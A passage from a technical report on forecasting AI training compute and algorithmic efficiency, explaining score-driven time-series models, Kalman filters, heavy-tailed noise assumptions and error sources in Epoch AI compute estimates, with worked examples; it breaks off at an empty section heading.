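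An analyst would need the joint distribution of the scores, which the Bayesian calculation produces, as well as the intervals, because the scores' errors are not independent. Many models took the same benchmarks, so an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty affects all of their scores. The Bayesian index also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty and every other interval is relative to them.

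The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) comes closer to modeling change over time. It measures four skills instead of one and uses a prior in which each release in a model family tends to improve on the previous one, and by more when more time separates them. The data can override this prior, which helps mainly because the data are sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have scores.

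The forecasts still assume that the recent growth rate will continue. For each plausible set of scores, the researchers find the record over time and extend it at its average rate over a year and a half. This carries the uncertainty in the scores into the forecast. Adding growth-rate shocks would widen the forecast intervals, and by more at longer horizons.

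## Updating the growth rate with the score

A Kalman filter revises its estimates in proportion to the forecast error, so a single compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of thirty can distort the estimated growth rate for years. Score-driven models also revise their estimates after every observation, but the size of the revision depends on the assumed noise distribution. With normal noise, the revision is the same as in a Kalman filter whose weights have stopped changing. If the distribution allows for occasional large errors, an extreme forecast error changes the estimated growth rate very little.

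### The general recursion

The analyst first chooses a probability distribution p(y<sub>t</sub> | f<sub>t</sub>) for the next observation, in which a parameter f changes over time. That parameter could be the level of log compute, its growth rate or the variance of the noise. After each observation it moves as follows:

$$f_{t+1} = \omega + \beta f_t + \alpha s_t, \qquad s_t = S_t\,\frac{\partial \log p(y_t \mid f_t)}{\partial f_t}$$

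The derivative, called the score, is positive if a higher f would have made the observation more probable and negative if a lower f would have. S<sub>t</sub> rescales the score, and α sets how far f moves in response.

The constants ω and β determine how f changes when the score is zero. (Here β is a fixed coefficient, not the growth rate.) If β lies between −1 and 1, f tends towards ω/(1 − β). If ω = 0 and β = 1, f keeps its last value, which suits a growth rate with no known normal value.

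Holý (2024), in *gasmodel*, credits two groups with the idea. In Amsterdam, Creal, Koopman and Lucas developed the general method, circulated it in 2008 and published it in 2013 as the generalized autoregressive score (GAS) model. In Cambridge, Harvey started from models of changing volatility and published a book on dynamic conditional score (DCS) models, also in 2013. GAS and DCS are both names for score-driven models.

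Many applications are in finance, where the changing parameter is often a variance. With normal noise and inverse-information scaling, the scaled score for the variance is the squared surprise minus the current variance, e<sub>t</sub>² − f<sub>t</sub>. Putting this into the recursion gives GARCH, the standard model of volatility since the 1980s.

The usual choices for S<sub>t</sub> are 1, the inverse of the Fisher information, and the square root of that inverse. The Fisher information is the variance of the score and measures how much one observation reveals about f. Scaling by the square root of the inverse gives s<sub>t</sub> a variance of one. Koopman and colleagues used this version in their simulations because it forecast more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

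For a level with constant noise, the choice of scaling only changes the units of α, but it matters when data quality varies. Suppose an analyst uses a noise standard deviation of 0.29 for compute estimates that Epoch AI grades as Confident and 0.91 for those it grades as Speculative. Without scaling, a given surprise moves the level about a tenth as far if the estimate is Speculative rather than Confident. With the square root it moves the level about a third as far, and with the full inverse it moves the level just as far, so the grades no longer affect the update.

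### Normal noise

Let f be the level, and let e<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t</sub> − f<sub>t</sub> be the surprise. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the log-likelihood of one observation and its derivative are

$$\log p = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{e_t^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial f_t} = \frac{e_t}{\sigma^2}$$

The Fisher information is 1/σ², so scaling by its inverse leaves s<sub>t</sub> = e<sub>t</sub>. With ω = 0 and β = 1, the recursion becomes

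$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \alpha e_t$$

A Kalman filter for a drifting level makes the same update once its weight has settled. Harvey uses this match to introduce score-driven models, by replacing the surprise in the Kalman filter with the score of some other distribution. The settled weight depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio q:

$$q = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha}$$

The state-space analyst estimates two variances and derives the weight from them. The score-driven analyst estimates the weight directly.

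Blasques, Gorgi and Koopman (2017), in *Accelerating GARCH and Score-Driven Models*, show that under this update the changes in y follow a moving-average model with θ = α − 1, the type of model Farmer and Lafond fitted to technology costs. If ω equals the average yearly step, the model also has drift. An α of 0 then gives a straight line, and an α of 1 gives the random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond's average θ of 0.25 implies an α of 1.25, so the next forecast moves by more than the surprise. A drifting level with independent measurement noise cannot produce this, because its weight on the surprise never exceeds one.

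### Student-t noise

The Student-t distribution gives large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does. Its density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + \frac{e_t^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

The degrees of freedom, ν, control the thickness of the tails. A small ν makes large errors more common, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the normal. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to f<sub>t</sub> gives the score:

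$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{e_t}{1 + e_t^2/(\nu\sigma^2)}$$

The first fraction is constant, so α can absorb it. What remains is a discounted surprise:

$$u_t = \frac{e_t}{1 + e_t^2/(\nu\sigma^2)}$$

For small surprises, u is almost equal to e. It reaches its maximum of σ√ν/2 when the surprise equals σ√ν, then falls towards zero as the surprise grows further. If large errors are fairly common, a very large surprise is probably one of them and is weak evidence about the true level. The drawback is that the model responds slowly when the level or growth rate really has jumped.

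The largest jump in the example series came in 2023, when the record rose by 1.3. The Kalman filter in the previous section predicted 25.04 and the record was 25.7, a surprise of 0.66. With the variances used there, the filter's weights would settle at 0.65 for the level and 0.20 for the growth rate. Under normal noise, the settled growth-rate weight raises the growth rate by 0.20 × 0.66 = 0.13.

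The Student-t example uses ν = 4 and σ = 0.5 so that νσ² = 1, which simplifies the arithmetic. The next section covers how to choose ν. The discounted surprise is 0.66/(1 + 0.66²) = 0.46, which raises the estimated growth rate by 0.09. The previous estimate was 0.50, or 3.2 times a year. The new estimate is 4.3 times a year with normal noise and 3.9 with Student-t noise.

| Surprise (log<sub>10</sub>) | As a factor | Change in growth rate, normal | Change in growth rate, Student-t |
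|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.66 (2023) | 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3.0 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

A surprise of 1.5, the outer limit of Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, moves the growth rate about as much as the 2023 jump did. Reducing the scale σ to 0.35 would cut the effect of the 2023 jump from 0.09 to 0.07.

### A trend model with two score updates

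A full trend model updates both the level m and the growth rate b. As in the previous section, a minus sign marks a prediction:

$$m_t^- = m_{t-1} + b_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = y_t - m_t^-$$
$$m_t = m_t^- + \kappa_\mu u_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \kappa_\beta u_t$$

The predicted level is the sum of last year's level and growth rate, so the log-likelihood has the same derivative with respect to each. The same discounted surprise, u<sub>t</sub>, can therefore be used to update both, with separate weights κ<sub>μ</sub> and κ<sub>β</sub>. For normal noise, u<sub>t</sub> equals e<sub>t</sub>.

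The table below starts from a level of 23.5 and a growth rate of 0.60, and uses the weights 0.65 and 0.20 throughout:

| Year | Record | Surprise, normal | Growth rate, normal | Surprise, Student-t | Growth rate, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 24.4 | −0.47 | 0.55 | −0.46 | 0.56 |
| 2023 | 25.7 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2024 | 25.7 | −0.46 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 0.58 |
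| 2025 | 26.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Both versions forecast about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for the end of 2028, as the Kalman filter did. The example series has no surprise large enough for the choice of distribution to matter much.

The normal version also gives almost the same margin of error as the Kalman filter, although it treats the current level and growth rate as known. Its variance for 2028 is 0.73, compared with 0.74. The variance of the surprises already includes the uncertainty about the level and growth rate.

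The choice of distribution would matter if the data contained a large error. Suppose Epoch AI had overestimated the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra by a factor of 31, making the 2023 record 27.2. The normal version would then raise its growth rate from 0.55 to 0.96, which is ninefold growth a year. The Student-t version would raise it from 0.56 to 0.64, slightly less than it does for the actual record.

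This protection does not last long in a record series. The false record would still stand at the end of 2025, because Grok 4's 26.7 is lower. By then the same error would have appeared in the data three years in a row, and the Student-t version would estimate the level at 27.2 and the growth rate at 0.75. Discounting large surprises works better in a sample of individual models, where most errors appear only once.

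### Estimation, starting values and software

The weights used so far came from assumed variances. An analyst would normally estimate them by maximum likelihood, as with the Kalman filter's variances. For Student-t noise, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_t \left[\log\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)} - \frac{1}{2}\log(\pi\nu\sigma^2) - \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{e_t^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

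Γ is the gamma function, which generalises the factorial.

The Student-t trend has four constants (κ<sub>μ</sub>, κ<sub>β</sub>, σ and ν) and two starting values, but the example series has only six observations. These barely constrain the weights even in a much simpler fit. With normal noise, the same starting values as above and no negative weights, maximum likelihood sets both weights to zero, which turns the model into a straight line. Raising only the growth-rate weight, κ<sub>β</sub>, to 0.20 divides the maximum likelihood by just 1.2. Raising κ<sub>μ</sub> to 0.65 as well divides the maximum by nine, but a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would still not reject this pair of weights.

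Holý suggests starting the updates at the long-run growth rate, ω/(1 − β) in the basic model, but this does not exist when β = 1, so the analyst has to supply a starting rate or estimate it. With weights of 0.65 and 0.20, about 14% of any change in the 2020 starting rate remains in the 2025 estimate. Starting from the 1.06 a year that OpenAI found in 2018, instead of 0.60, would raise the final growth rate from 0.63 to 0.69 and make the 2028 forecast 1.8 times as high.

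In a stable filter, the effect of the starting values fades over time. In the normal trend model, stability requires both weights to be positive and 2κ<sub>μ</sub> + κ<sub>β</sub> to be less than 4. If κ<sub>β</sub> is zero, the growth rate never changes from its starting value.

The Student-t trend has no equally simple rule. Beyond the peak of u, a larger surprise produces a smaller correction, so two runs with different starting values can briefly move apart. The conditions are easier when f returns to a long-run value. Harvey shows that a Student-t model of the level is then stationary whenever β lies between −1 and 1, if the model is correct.

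Before fitting any of these models, an analyst can test whether a parameter changes. In a test Harvey describes, the analyst fits the model with the parameter held constant and checks whether the scores are correlated over time. If a model of yearly steps assumes a constant growth rate but the rate drifts slowly, neighbouring scores will tend to be positively correlated. With normal noise, the test amounts to checking the correlation between neighbouring steps. That correlation is negative in the example series, so the test gives no sign of drift.

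Several free packages fit score-driven models. Holý's gasmodel, for the R language, offers 36 distributions and accepts missing values and fixed coefficients. PyFlux does similar work in Python and ScoreDrivenModels.jl in Julia, and Time Series Lab has a menu interface. To fit the trend model in a package with a single changing parameter, an analyst can rewrite it in terms of the predicted level:

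$$m_{t+1}^- = 2m_t^- - m_{t-1}^- + (\kappa_\mu + \kappa_\beta)\,u_t - \kappa_\mu u_{t-1}$$

This is a score recursion with two lags, in which the analyst fixes the coefficients on the past levels at 2 and −1.

### What the optimality results prove

Papers on score-driven models often justify the method by calling the update optimal, a claim that goes back to *Information Theoretic Optimality of Observation Driven Time Series Models* by Blasques, Koopman and Lucas (2015). They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the model's density, which is zero only when the two match. Their main result was that only score-based updates always reduce the local divergence, however wrong the model is.

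The improvement is only local, meaning that it holds for small updates and for the divergence measured over a narrow range of values around the newest observation. It also concerns the distribution that produced that observation, but a forecaster needs the distribution of the next observation. The improvement carries over to that distribution only if the true distribution changes smoothly.

A more serious objection comes from de Punder, Dimitriadis and Lange (2026), in *Expected Kullback-Leibler-based characterizations of score-driven updates*. They accept the 2015 proofs but argue that the local criterion is empty. Let p be the true density and B the narrow range around the observation. The update changes the local divergence by

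$$\int_B \left[\log f_{\text{old}}(x) - \log f_{\text{new}}(x)\right] p(x)\,dx$$

A small score update raises the model's density around the observation, so the bracket is negative throughout B and the integral is negative for any p. The update therefore counts as an improvement under this criterion even when the old density was exactly right and the observation was a fluke. Blasques, Koopman and Lucas published an amendment in 2018. De Punder and colleagues cite it when they mention known problems with the measure, and add that other researchers still cite the 2015 paper as the standard justification.

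Two papers from 2024 replaced the local criterion with averages over possible observations. Gorgi, Lauria and Luati showed that small enough score updates bring the parameter closer, on average, to its best-fitting value. Creal, Koopman, Lucas and Zamojski proved a similar result using a scaling that depends on the unknown true density. According to de Punder and colleagues, both guarantees effectively require the log density to be concave in the parameter. This requirement excludes the Student-t model of the level, the version of most interest for noisy compute data.

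De Punder and colleagues instead average the divergence over two independent draws from the true distribution, using one to update the model and the other to evaluate it. They prove that a sufficiently small update reduces this expected divergence if and only if the average update points in the same direction as the average score. Score-driven updates meet this condition unless the average score is zero, and the proof covers the Student-t level model. Other update rules, including the Kalman filter, can also meet the condition.

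They also derive how large a step can be. For a level with normal noise, where the prediction is off by d, the limit becomes

$$\alpha < \frac{2d^2}{d^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With measurement noise of 0.3 and a weight of 0.65, the update improves the estimate of the level on average only if the prediction was off by more than 0.21. If the prediction was closer than that, the noise in the new observation adds more error than the update removes. The theorem shows that the score gives a good direction, but the right step size depends on the prediction error, which the forecaster cannot observe.

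*Consistency, distributional convergence, and optimality of time-varying parameters in score-driven models* (Beutner, Lin and Lucas, 2026) shows that the whole path of estimates converges to the best-fitting path as observations within a fixed period become denser, even if the model is badly misspecified. The paper's application uses share prices recorded during the trading day, which are far more frequent than frontier model releases.

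### Accuracy compared with state-space models

Most of the evidence on how well score-driven models forecast comes from simulations. In the study cited in the first section, Koopman and colleagues generated 1,000 series of 4,000 observations from each of nine state-space models, all with a hidden parameter that varied slowly, with a persistence coefficient of 0.98. They estimated every competing model on the first 2,000 observations of each series, then predicted the parameter one step ahead for the other 2,000. This gave two million forecasts from each competing model for each state-space model.

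The loss of at most 2.5% depends on the choice of distribution. For six of the nine designs in the 2012 working paper, the next table gives the increase in mean squared error relative to the correct state-space model. The moment-based models in the last column update using a simple function of the data, such as the squared observation.

| Simulated data | Score-driven, same distribution | Score-driven, heavier tails | Moment-based, same distribution |
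|---|---|---|---|
| Counts (Poisson) | 0.5% | – | 5.9% |
| Intensity (exponential) | 20.0% | 2.2% | 26.0% |
| Durations (Weibull) | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Volatility (normal) | 20.3% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Volatility (Student-t) | 0.4% | – | 14.5% |
| Dependence (Student-t copula) | 0.6% | – | 43.0% |

In a state-space model, random shocks to a hidden parameter spread out the distribution of the next observation. A score-driven model has no such shocks, so heavier tails help by making its distribution wider. An analyst who copies the noise distribution from a state-space model can lose a fifth in accuracy.

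Koopman and colleagues also reversed the experiment and simulated data from score-driven models. The state-space models then had up to eight times the error of the correct model, though both errors were small in absolute terms. In the published version, from 2016, they reach the same general conclusion and support it with forecasts of real volatility data.

None of the nine simulation designs has a drifting level or a trend, so they give only indirect support for the score-driven version when a trend has heavy-tailed noise. The omission hardly matters when the noise is normal, because the score-driven version then matches the steady-state Kalman filter.

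### Adapting the step size

A constant weight is a compromise between ignoring noise and responding to change. Accelerated updating lets the weight itself vary. In their 2017 paper, Blasques and colleagues drive it with the product of the two latest scaled scores:

$$\alpha_t = e^{g_{t+1}/2}, \qquad g_{t+1} = \omega_g + \beta_g g_t + \alpha_g s_t s_{t-1}$$

The weight rises after two surprises in the same direction, which suggest that the estimate is lagging, and falls after two in opposite directions, which suggest that the filter is responding to noise.

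They tested this on simulated series of 1,000 observations. When the mean switched every 200 observations between two values three noise standard deviations apart, acceleration reduced the root mean squared error by 18%. When the mean never changed, the extra constants raised the error by 3%.

They also forecast quarterly US inflation with Student-t models fitted to data going back to 1952. For forecasts a year ahead, the mean squared error was 13% higher without acceleration. At shorter horizons, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

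In the example series, the surprises alternate in sign each year. All four products are therefore negative, so acceleration would lower the weights after each observation from 2022 onwards. This agrees with the maximum-likelihood fit, but the alternation partly reflects the choice of measurement date. In any case, six values are too few to estimate three more constants.

Implicit updating deals with steps that are too large. An ordinary score-driven model calculates the slope of the log-likelihood at the prediction and follows it in a straight line, which can overshoot. Lange, van Os and van Dijk (2026), in *Implicit score-driven filters for time-varying parameter models*, choose the new estimate by maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty for moving away from the prediction f<sup>−</sup>:

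$$f = \arg\max_{x}\left[\log p(y_t \mid x) - \frac{(x - f^-)^2}{2H}\right]$$

A larger H allows a larger move. The solution satisfies an equation like the ordinary update, except that it evaluates the score at the new estimate instead of the old one. For a level with normal noise, this gives

$$f = f^- + \frac{H}{H + \sigma^2}\,e_t$$

If H is the variance of the prediction error, the implicit update is exactly the Kalman update. With the variances from the previous section, H settles at 0.167 and σ² is 0.09, so the implicit update gives the surprise a weight of 0.65. An ordinary, unscaled score step with α = H gives it a weight of H/σ², or 1.9. For a surprise of 0.66, the ordinary step would raise the level by 1.2, well past the observation. An analyst who estimates α would usually avoid such a value, but the implicit update cannot overshoot for any value of H.

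The implicit form also suits data that vary in quality. With H at 0.167, a Confident compute estimate gets a weight of about 0.66 and a Speculative one 0.17, and the forecaster does not have to choose a scaling. Lange and colleagues prove that the method is stable for every step size when the log density is concave. This guarantee again does not cover the Student-t level model, but they report one application, to interest-rate spreads, in which implicit updating did better even without concavity.

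### Applying the method to AI data

No one appears to have published a score-driven model fitted to training compute or algorithmic efficiency yet. The most similar model is Farmer and Lafond's moving-average model of technology costs, in which the growth rate is constant.

A lack of data is a plausible reason for the gap. The theory behind the estimates and their standard errors describes their behavior as a series becomes very long. In the simulations by Koopman and colleagues, a deviation in the hidden parameter took about 34 observations to fade by half, so the estimation sample covered nearly 60 half-lives. The 47 frontier models in the regression by O'Neill and colleagues may provide only as much information as about 16 independent ones, which is very little for estimating two weights, a scale, a tail thickness and two starting values. The usual standard errors also fail when the best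 estimate of a weight is zero, because they assume that the true value could lie on either side of zero.

Errors shared by related models, such as those in the PaLM family, also distort the updates. With normal noise, if PaLM's estimate is too high by e, the first of the family's four entries raises the growth rate by 0.20e and the level by 0.65e. If the other three follow at almost the same date, the totals reach 0.30e and 0.98e. A Kalman filter that treats the four errors as independent also overreacts, but by less, because its weights shrink as observations accumulate. Keeping only one entry per base model avoids most of the problem.

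Uneven spacing is harder to handle because the basic recursion takes one step per observation, whether the gap is 23 days or 14 months. Starting from its uncertainty at the end of 2025, the Kalman filter of the previous section would add 14% of a surprise to the growth rate after 23 days and 22% after 14 months, whereas a fixed weight of 0.20 would be the same after either gap. One practical compromise is to take the weights from the Kalman filter's variance equations and replace only the surprise with its Student-t version. This handles both irregular dates and gross errors, though none of the optimality theorems above was proved for this combination.

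With so few observations, fixing the weights from outside evidence and reporting how the forecast changes with them is safer. In the example series, with normal noise and a level weight of 0.65, raising the growth-rate weight from 0 to 0.40 increases the final growth rate only from 0.60 to 0.65. The 2028 forecast rises by a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with its margin of error.

The NanoGPT speedrun would be a better first test, but it needs a different version of the model. Its measurements are nearly exact, so a large improvement is real, and a Student-t update of the level would wrongly discount it as measurement error. The level should follow each record in full (κ<sub>μ</sub> = 1, with the ordinary surprise e), and only the growth rate should use the discounted surprise. A single trick would then lower the predicted training time permanently without implying that such tricks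 will arrive faster.

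## Choosing the noise assumptions

The forecasts so far all put the record for the end of 2028 at 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, but their 90% intervals range in width from a factor of 12 to a factor of about 450. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about noise.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units. If it is measurement noise, a forecaster who knew the true trend would have a 90% chance of coming within a factor of 3.1 of the recorded value, at any horizon. Its effect on the fitted line averages out, because the mean of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n. If it is process noise in the level, ten independent yearly shocks add up to a standard deviation of 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the 90% margin ten years ahead is a factor of 36.

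### Estimating the split from successive changes

Measurement noise makes neighbouring yearly steps negatively correlated, and lasting shocks to the level do not. For a random walk with drift measured with noise, let γ<sub>0</sub> be the variance of the steps and γ<sub>1</sub> the covariance of neighbouring steps. The two noise variances are then

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = -\gamma_1, \qquad \sigma_\eta^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\gamma_1$$

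The two versions of the example series give very different answers:

| | Year-end series | Mid-year series |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the steps | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Covariance of neighbouring steps | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Correlation of neighbouring steps | −0.85 | −0.31 |
| Implied measurement variance | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Implied level-shock variance | −0.22 | 0.06 |

A variance can't be negative, so the best fit to the year-end series sets the level shocks to zero. The mid-year series, built from the same ten record-setting models, gives level shocks slightly larger than the measurement noise.

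Five independent, normally distributed steps have an expected sample correlation of −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the mid-year value of −0.31 is uninformative. The year-end value of −0.85 is almost the lowest possible with five steps, and fewer than one in a thousand series of independent steps would have a value this low. Measurement noise alone would give a true correlation of −0.5, so the timing of large releases around the end of the year probably contributes too.

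Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with technology costs, although their series ran for 8 to 79 years. Their estimates of θ were at or near the limits of ±1 for eight of the 53 technologies. Five of the eight were at −1, which would mean that all the scatter was measurement noise. Farmer and Lafond therefore used one pooled value for every technology. Lafond and colleagues likewise treat the correlation as known in their variance formula.

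Even a much longer series may not be enough to separate process noise from measurement noise. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated 1,400 series of 100 observations each from a simple state-space model, then estimated the model's constants from each series. In 30% of the series, the error in the hidden level was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true constants. The estimated measurement noise was often close to zero, which made the filter follow every noisy observation. The problems were worst when measurement noise was larger than process noise, and they persisted in series of 500 observations.

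These results probably overstate the difficulty for training compute, because the simulated level kept returning to zero. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues let the level drift freely, the problems were milder. They also found that estimation can fail even when the analyst supplies the correct measurement variance. For a short series, it is safer to take the measurement variance from outside evidence and show the forecast for several values of the process variance.

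### Turning an error factor into a variance

The main outside evidence is the stated accuracy of the compute estimates. If an estimate is within a factor F of the truth with 90% probability and the logarithmic errors are normal, their standard deviation is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon = \frac{\log_{10} F}{1.645}$$

If an estimate falls within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time, the standard deviation of its error in log10 units is 0.477/1.645 = 0.29, and the variance is 0.084. The standard deviation would be 0.48 if the estimate were that accurate only 68% of the time, and 0.24 at 95%. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three but gave no probability, so an analyst has to assume one.

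An analyst can also build the variance from the separate uncertainties in an estimate. If utilisation lies between 30% and 50% with 90% probability, its standard deviation is about 0.07 in log10 units. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI did not know the number format, which could change the compute by a factor of four. An estimate midway between the two possibilities on a log scale is off by a factor of two, or 0.30. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.07² + 0.30²) = 0.31, nearly all of it from the number format.

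The year-to-year changes in the series provide a rough check. Independent errors at Epoch AI's middle grade would give these changes a variance of at least 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, more than twice the observed 0.32. Either the estimates for record-setting models are more accurate than that grade implies, or their errors are shared across years and partly cancel when we subtract one year's estimate from the next. Five changes are too few to be sure of either explanation.

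### Heavy tails

A few residuals much larger than the rest suggest heavy tails. In a large sample, an analyst can check for them by plotting the residuals against normal quantiles or comparing the likelihoods of normal and Student-t models. In a sample of six, no value can lie more than 2.04 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a search for "three-sigma" outliers would never find any.

An analyst with so little data can choose the degrees of freedom, ν, by deciding how often gross errors occur. Each row below has the same 90% interval, a factor of three in either direction:

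| Distribution | Scale σ | Errors larger than tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 0.26 | 1 in 290 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 0.22 | 1 in 90 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.20 | 1 in 60 |

If all 1,429 compute figures in Epoch AI's data were this accurate, normal noise would imply that about one is off by a factor of ten or more, while Student-t noise with ν = 4 would imply about 16. The hundredfold revision of AlphaGo Zero's figure and the mismatch between the FLAN and LaMDA figures make the heavier tails more plausible. A ν of 3 or 4 is a reasonable starting point, and refitting with ν = 10 would show how much the result depends on that choice.

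The Student-t score is the right remedy only if the measurement noise, rather than the level shocks, has heavy tails. In simulations with Student-t shocks to the level, Farmer and Lafond found that heavy tails increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons. They saw little sign of heavy tails in the cost data.

Deleting extreme observations is a cruder remedy. Artemova and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia treated all of 2020 as missing when constructing its state economic indices. Their own model kept the pandemic observations by combining Student-t noise with changing volatility. For compute data, deletion makes sense after an analyst has found a specific mistake, but a large residual alone could reflect the start of faster growth.

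### Errors shared by a laboratory or a method

Shared errors show up as residuals from one laboratory, paper or estimation method that lie mostly on the same side of the trend. To check, an analyst can group the residuals and measure the correlation within groups. If n errors have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

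independent errors.

Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between language models from the same paper. One paper in their data, on Meta's OPT models, contributed 14 models. By this formula, those 14 provide as much information as two independent models, and three of them as much as 1.6. Limiting each paper to three models, as the main analysis did, therefore loses little information.

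A more complete remedy is to include the correlation in the likelihood and resample whole papers instead of individual models. When Ho and colleagues did this, the doubling time for efficiency changed only from 8.4 to 8.1 months, but the lower end of its 95% interval fell from 4.5 to 2.9 months, which raised the fastest plausible growth from about 6-fold to almost 18-fold a year. This upper limit is imprecise because, with 100 resamples, it depends on the two or three most extreme results.

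A shared error that stays constant changes the level of the series but not its growth rate. If every hardware-based estimate assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure is 30%, all of them are 0.12 log10 units too high. A change of method does affect the growth rate. If benchmark-based estimates were on average too high by a factor of 2.2 and gradually replaced accurate ones over five years, the apparent growth rate would be 0.07 log10 units a year too high.

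### Volatility that changes over time

When volatility changes, large residuals cluster in some periods and small ones in others. The usual test is to check whether squared residuals are correlated over time, but this requires dozens of observations. If the cause is known, such as a fall in disclosure that lowers the confidence grades, it is enough to give each grade its own measurement variance.

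If the cause is unknown, a score-driven model can update the variance. Let f be the logarithm of σ², z the surprise divided by σ, and g the density assumed for z. The score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{2}\left[z\,\psi(z) - 1\right], \qquad \psi(z) = -\frac{d \log g(z)}{dz}$$

*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) emphasises that the assumed noise distribution determines, through ψ, how strongly volatility responds to a new observation. For normal noise, ψ(z) = z, and an observation with z = 4 gives a score of 7.5, compared with 1.5 for Student-t noise with ν = 4. With normal noise, one bad compute estimate could therefore widen the model's forecast intervals for years.

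*Online Learning of Scale Parameters in Score-Driven Filters* (Lillo, Livieri and Palmari, 2026) uses "scale parameter" to mean the weight on the score, not the size of the noise. In a drifting-level model with normal noise, this is the Kalman filter's weight, so learning it from the data means learning the split between measurement and process noise. By the formula in the previous section, a weight of 0.3 implies that the variance of the level shocks is 0.13 times that of the measurement noise, and a weight of 0.65 implies 1.2 times.

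Accelerated updating already adjusts the weight using the product of the two latest scores. Lillo and colleagues show that, for a single unscaled parameter, this product indicates on average which way to move the weight to improve the next prediction. They also keep the weight between fixed limits. For eleven of twelve stock indices, the bounded weight gave better predictions on average than a constant weight, although the evidence from individual markets was mixed. Their performance guarantees require a convex loss, which Student-t noise does not generally provide.

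### One-sided departures in a record

A record series has many flat stretches and a few large jumps. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and it raised the record sevenfold. A model with symmetric shocks around a drift fits such data poorly. Signs of a poor fit include skewed steps, repeated values and a record that rises faster than the average of the ten largest models.

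Always taking the largest estimate can bias the record upward considerably. If five laboratories train equally large models and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.29, the largest estimate is on average 0.34 too high, a factor of 2.2. With the standard deviation of 0.91 for Epoch AI's lowest grade, the bias is 1.06, a factor of 11. A steady decline in data quality could therefore make the record grow faster than the models do. Missing estimates for the largest models have the opposite effect.

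A better approach is to model individual training runs and compute the record from them. With only the record available, an analyst can at least treat flat years differently. A year without a new record shows that no known run exceeded the old record R, but not how large that year's largest run was. The likelihood should then include the probability of a value at or below R,

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{R - m^-}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

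where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m<sup>−</sup> is the predicted size of the year's largest run and V its variance. The ordinary filter instead treats the repeated value as a new measurement.

### Carrying efficiency errors into the forecast

An efficiency series comes from a statistical model with its own estimation errors. Ho and colleagues estimate a single growth rate, which implies a straight path. A time-series model fitted to that path would estimate zero noise and give a forecast interval of zero width.

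Yet over three years, their 95% interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, implies efficiency growth of anywhere between 6-fold and 260-fold.

Changes to the statistical model can matter more than sampling error. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best-performing versions of their statistical model, the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. In a separate test, they counted repeated passes over the training data. The median was 3.5 months when they left out the roughly 90 AI models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months when they assumed a single pass for those models.

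Resampling carries these errors into the forecast:

1. Draw papers at random with replacement, keeping the models in each paper together.
2. Add a random error to each compute estimate according to its confidence grade, including any error it shares with related models.
3. Choose one of the plausible model versions, refit it and calculate the efficiency path.
4. Simulate future growth from that path, with process noise added.
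5. Repeat several thousand times and take the interval from all the simulated outcomes.

For a forecast of effective compute, each repetition should use the same altered compute values in both series. This preserves the negative correlation between their errors.

In joint estimation, the analyst treats efficiency as a hidden series inside the scaling law and estimates its path, the law's constants and the noise variances in a single model. Estimates for years with few AI models then draw on data from neighbouring years, and the analyst does not treat estimation errors as real changes in efficiency. However, priors would strongly affect the result, as they do for the drift in compute growth.

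Neither method can correct an error that affects every model version, so it helps to check the fitted rate against individual models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with models that matched an earlier capability level using less compute than any previous model. This check can reveal a badly wrong fit, but it uses the same compute estimates, so it shares their errors.

### Three-year forecasts under different assumptions

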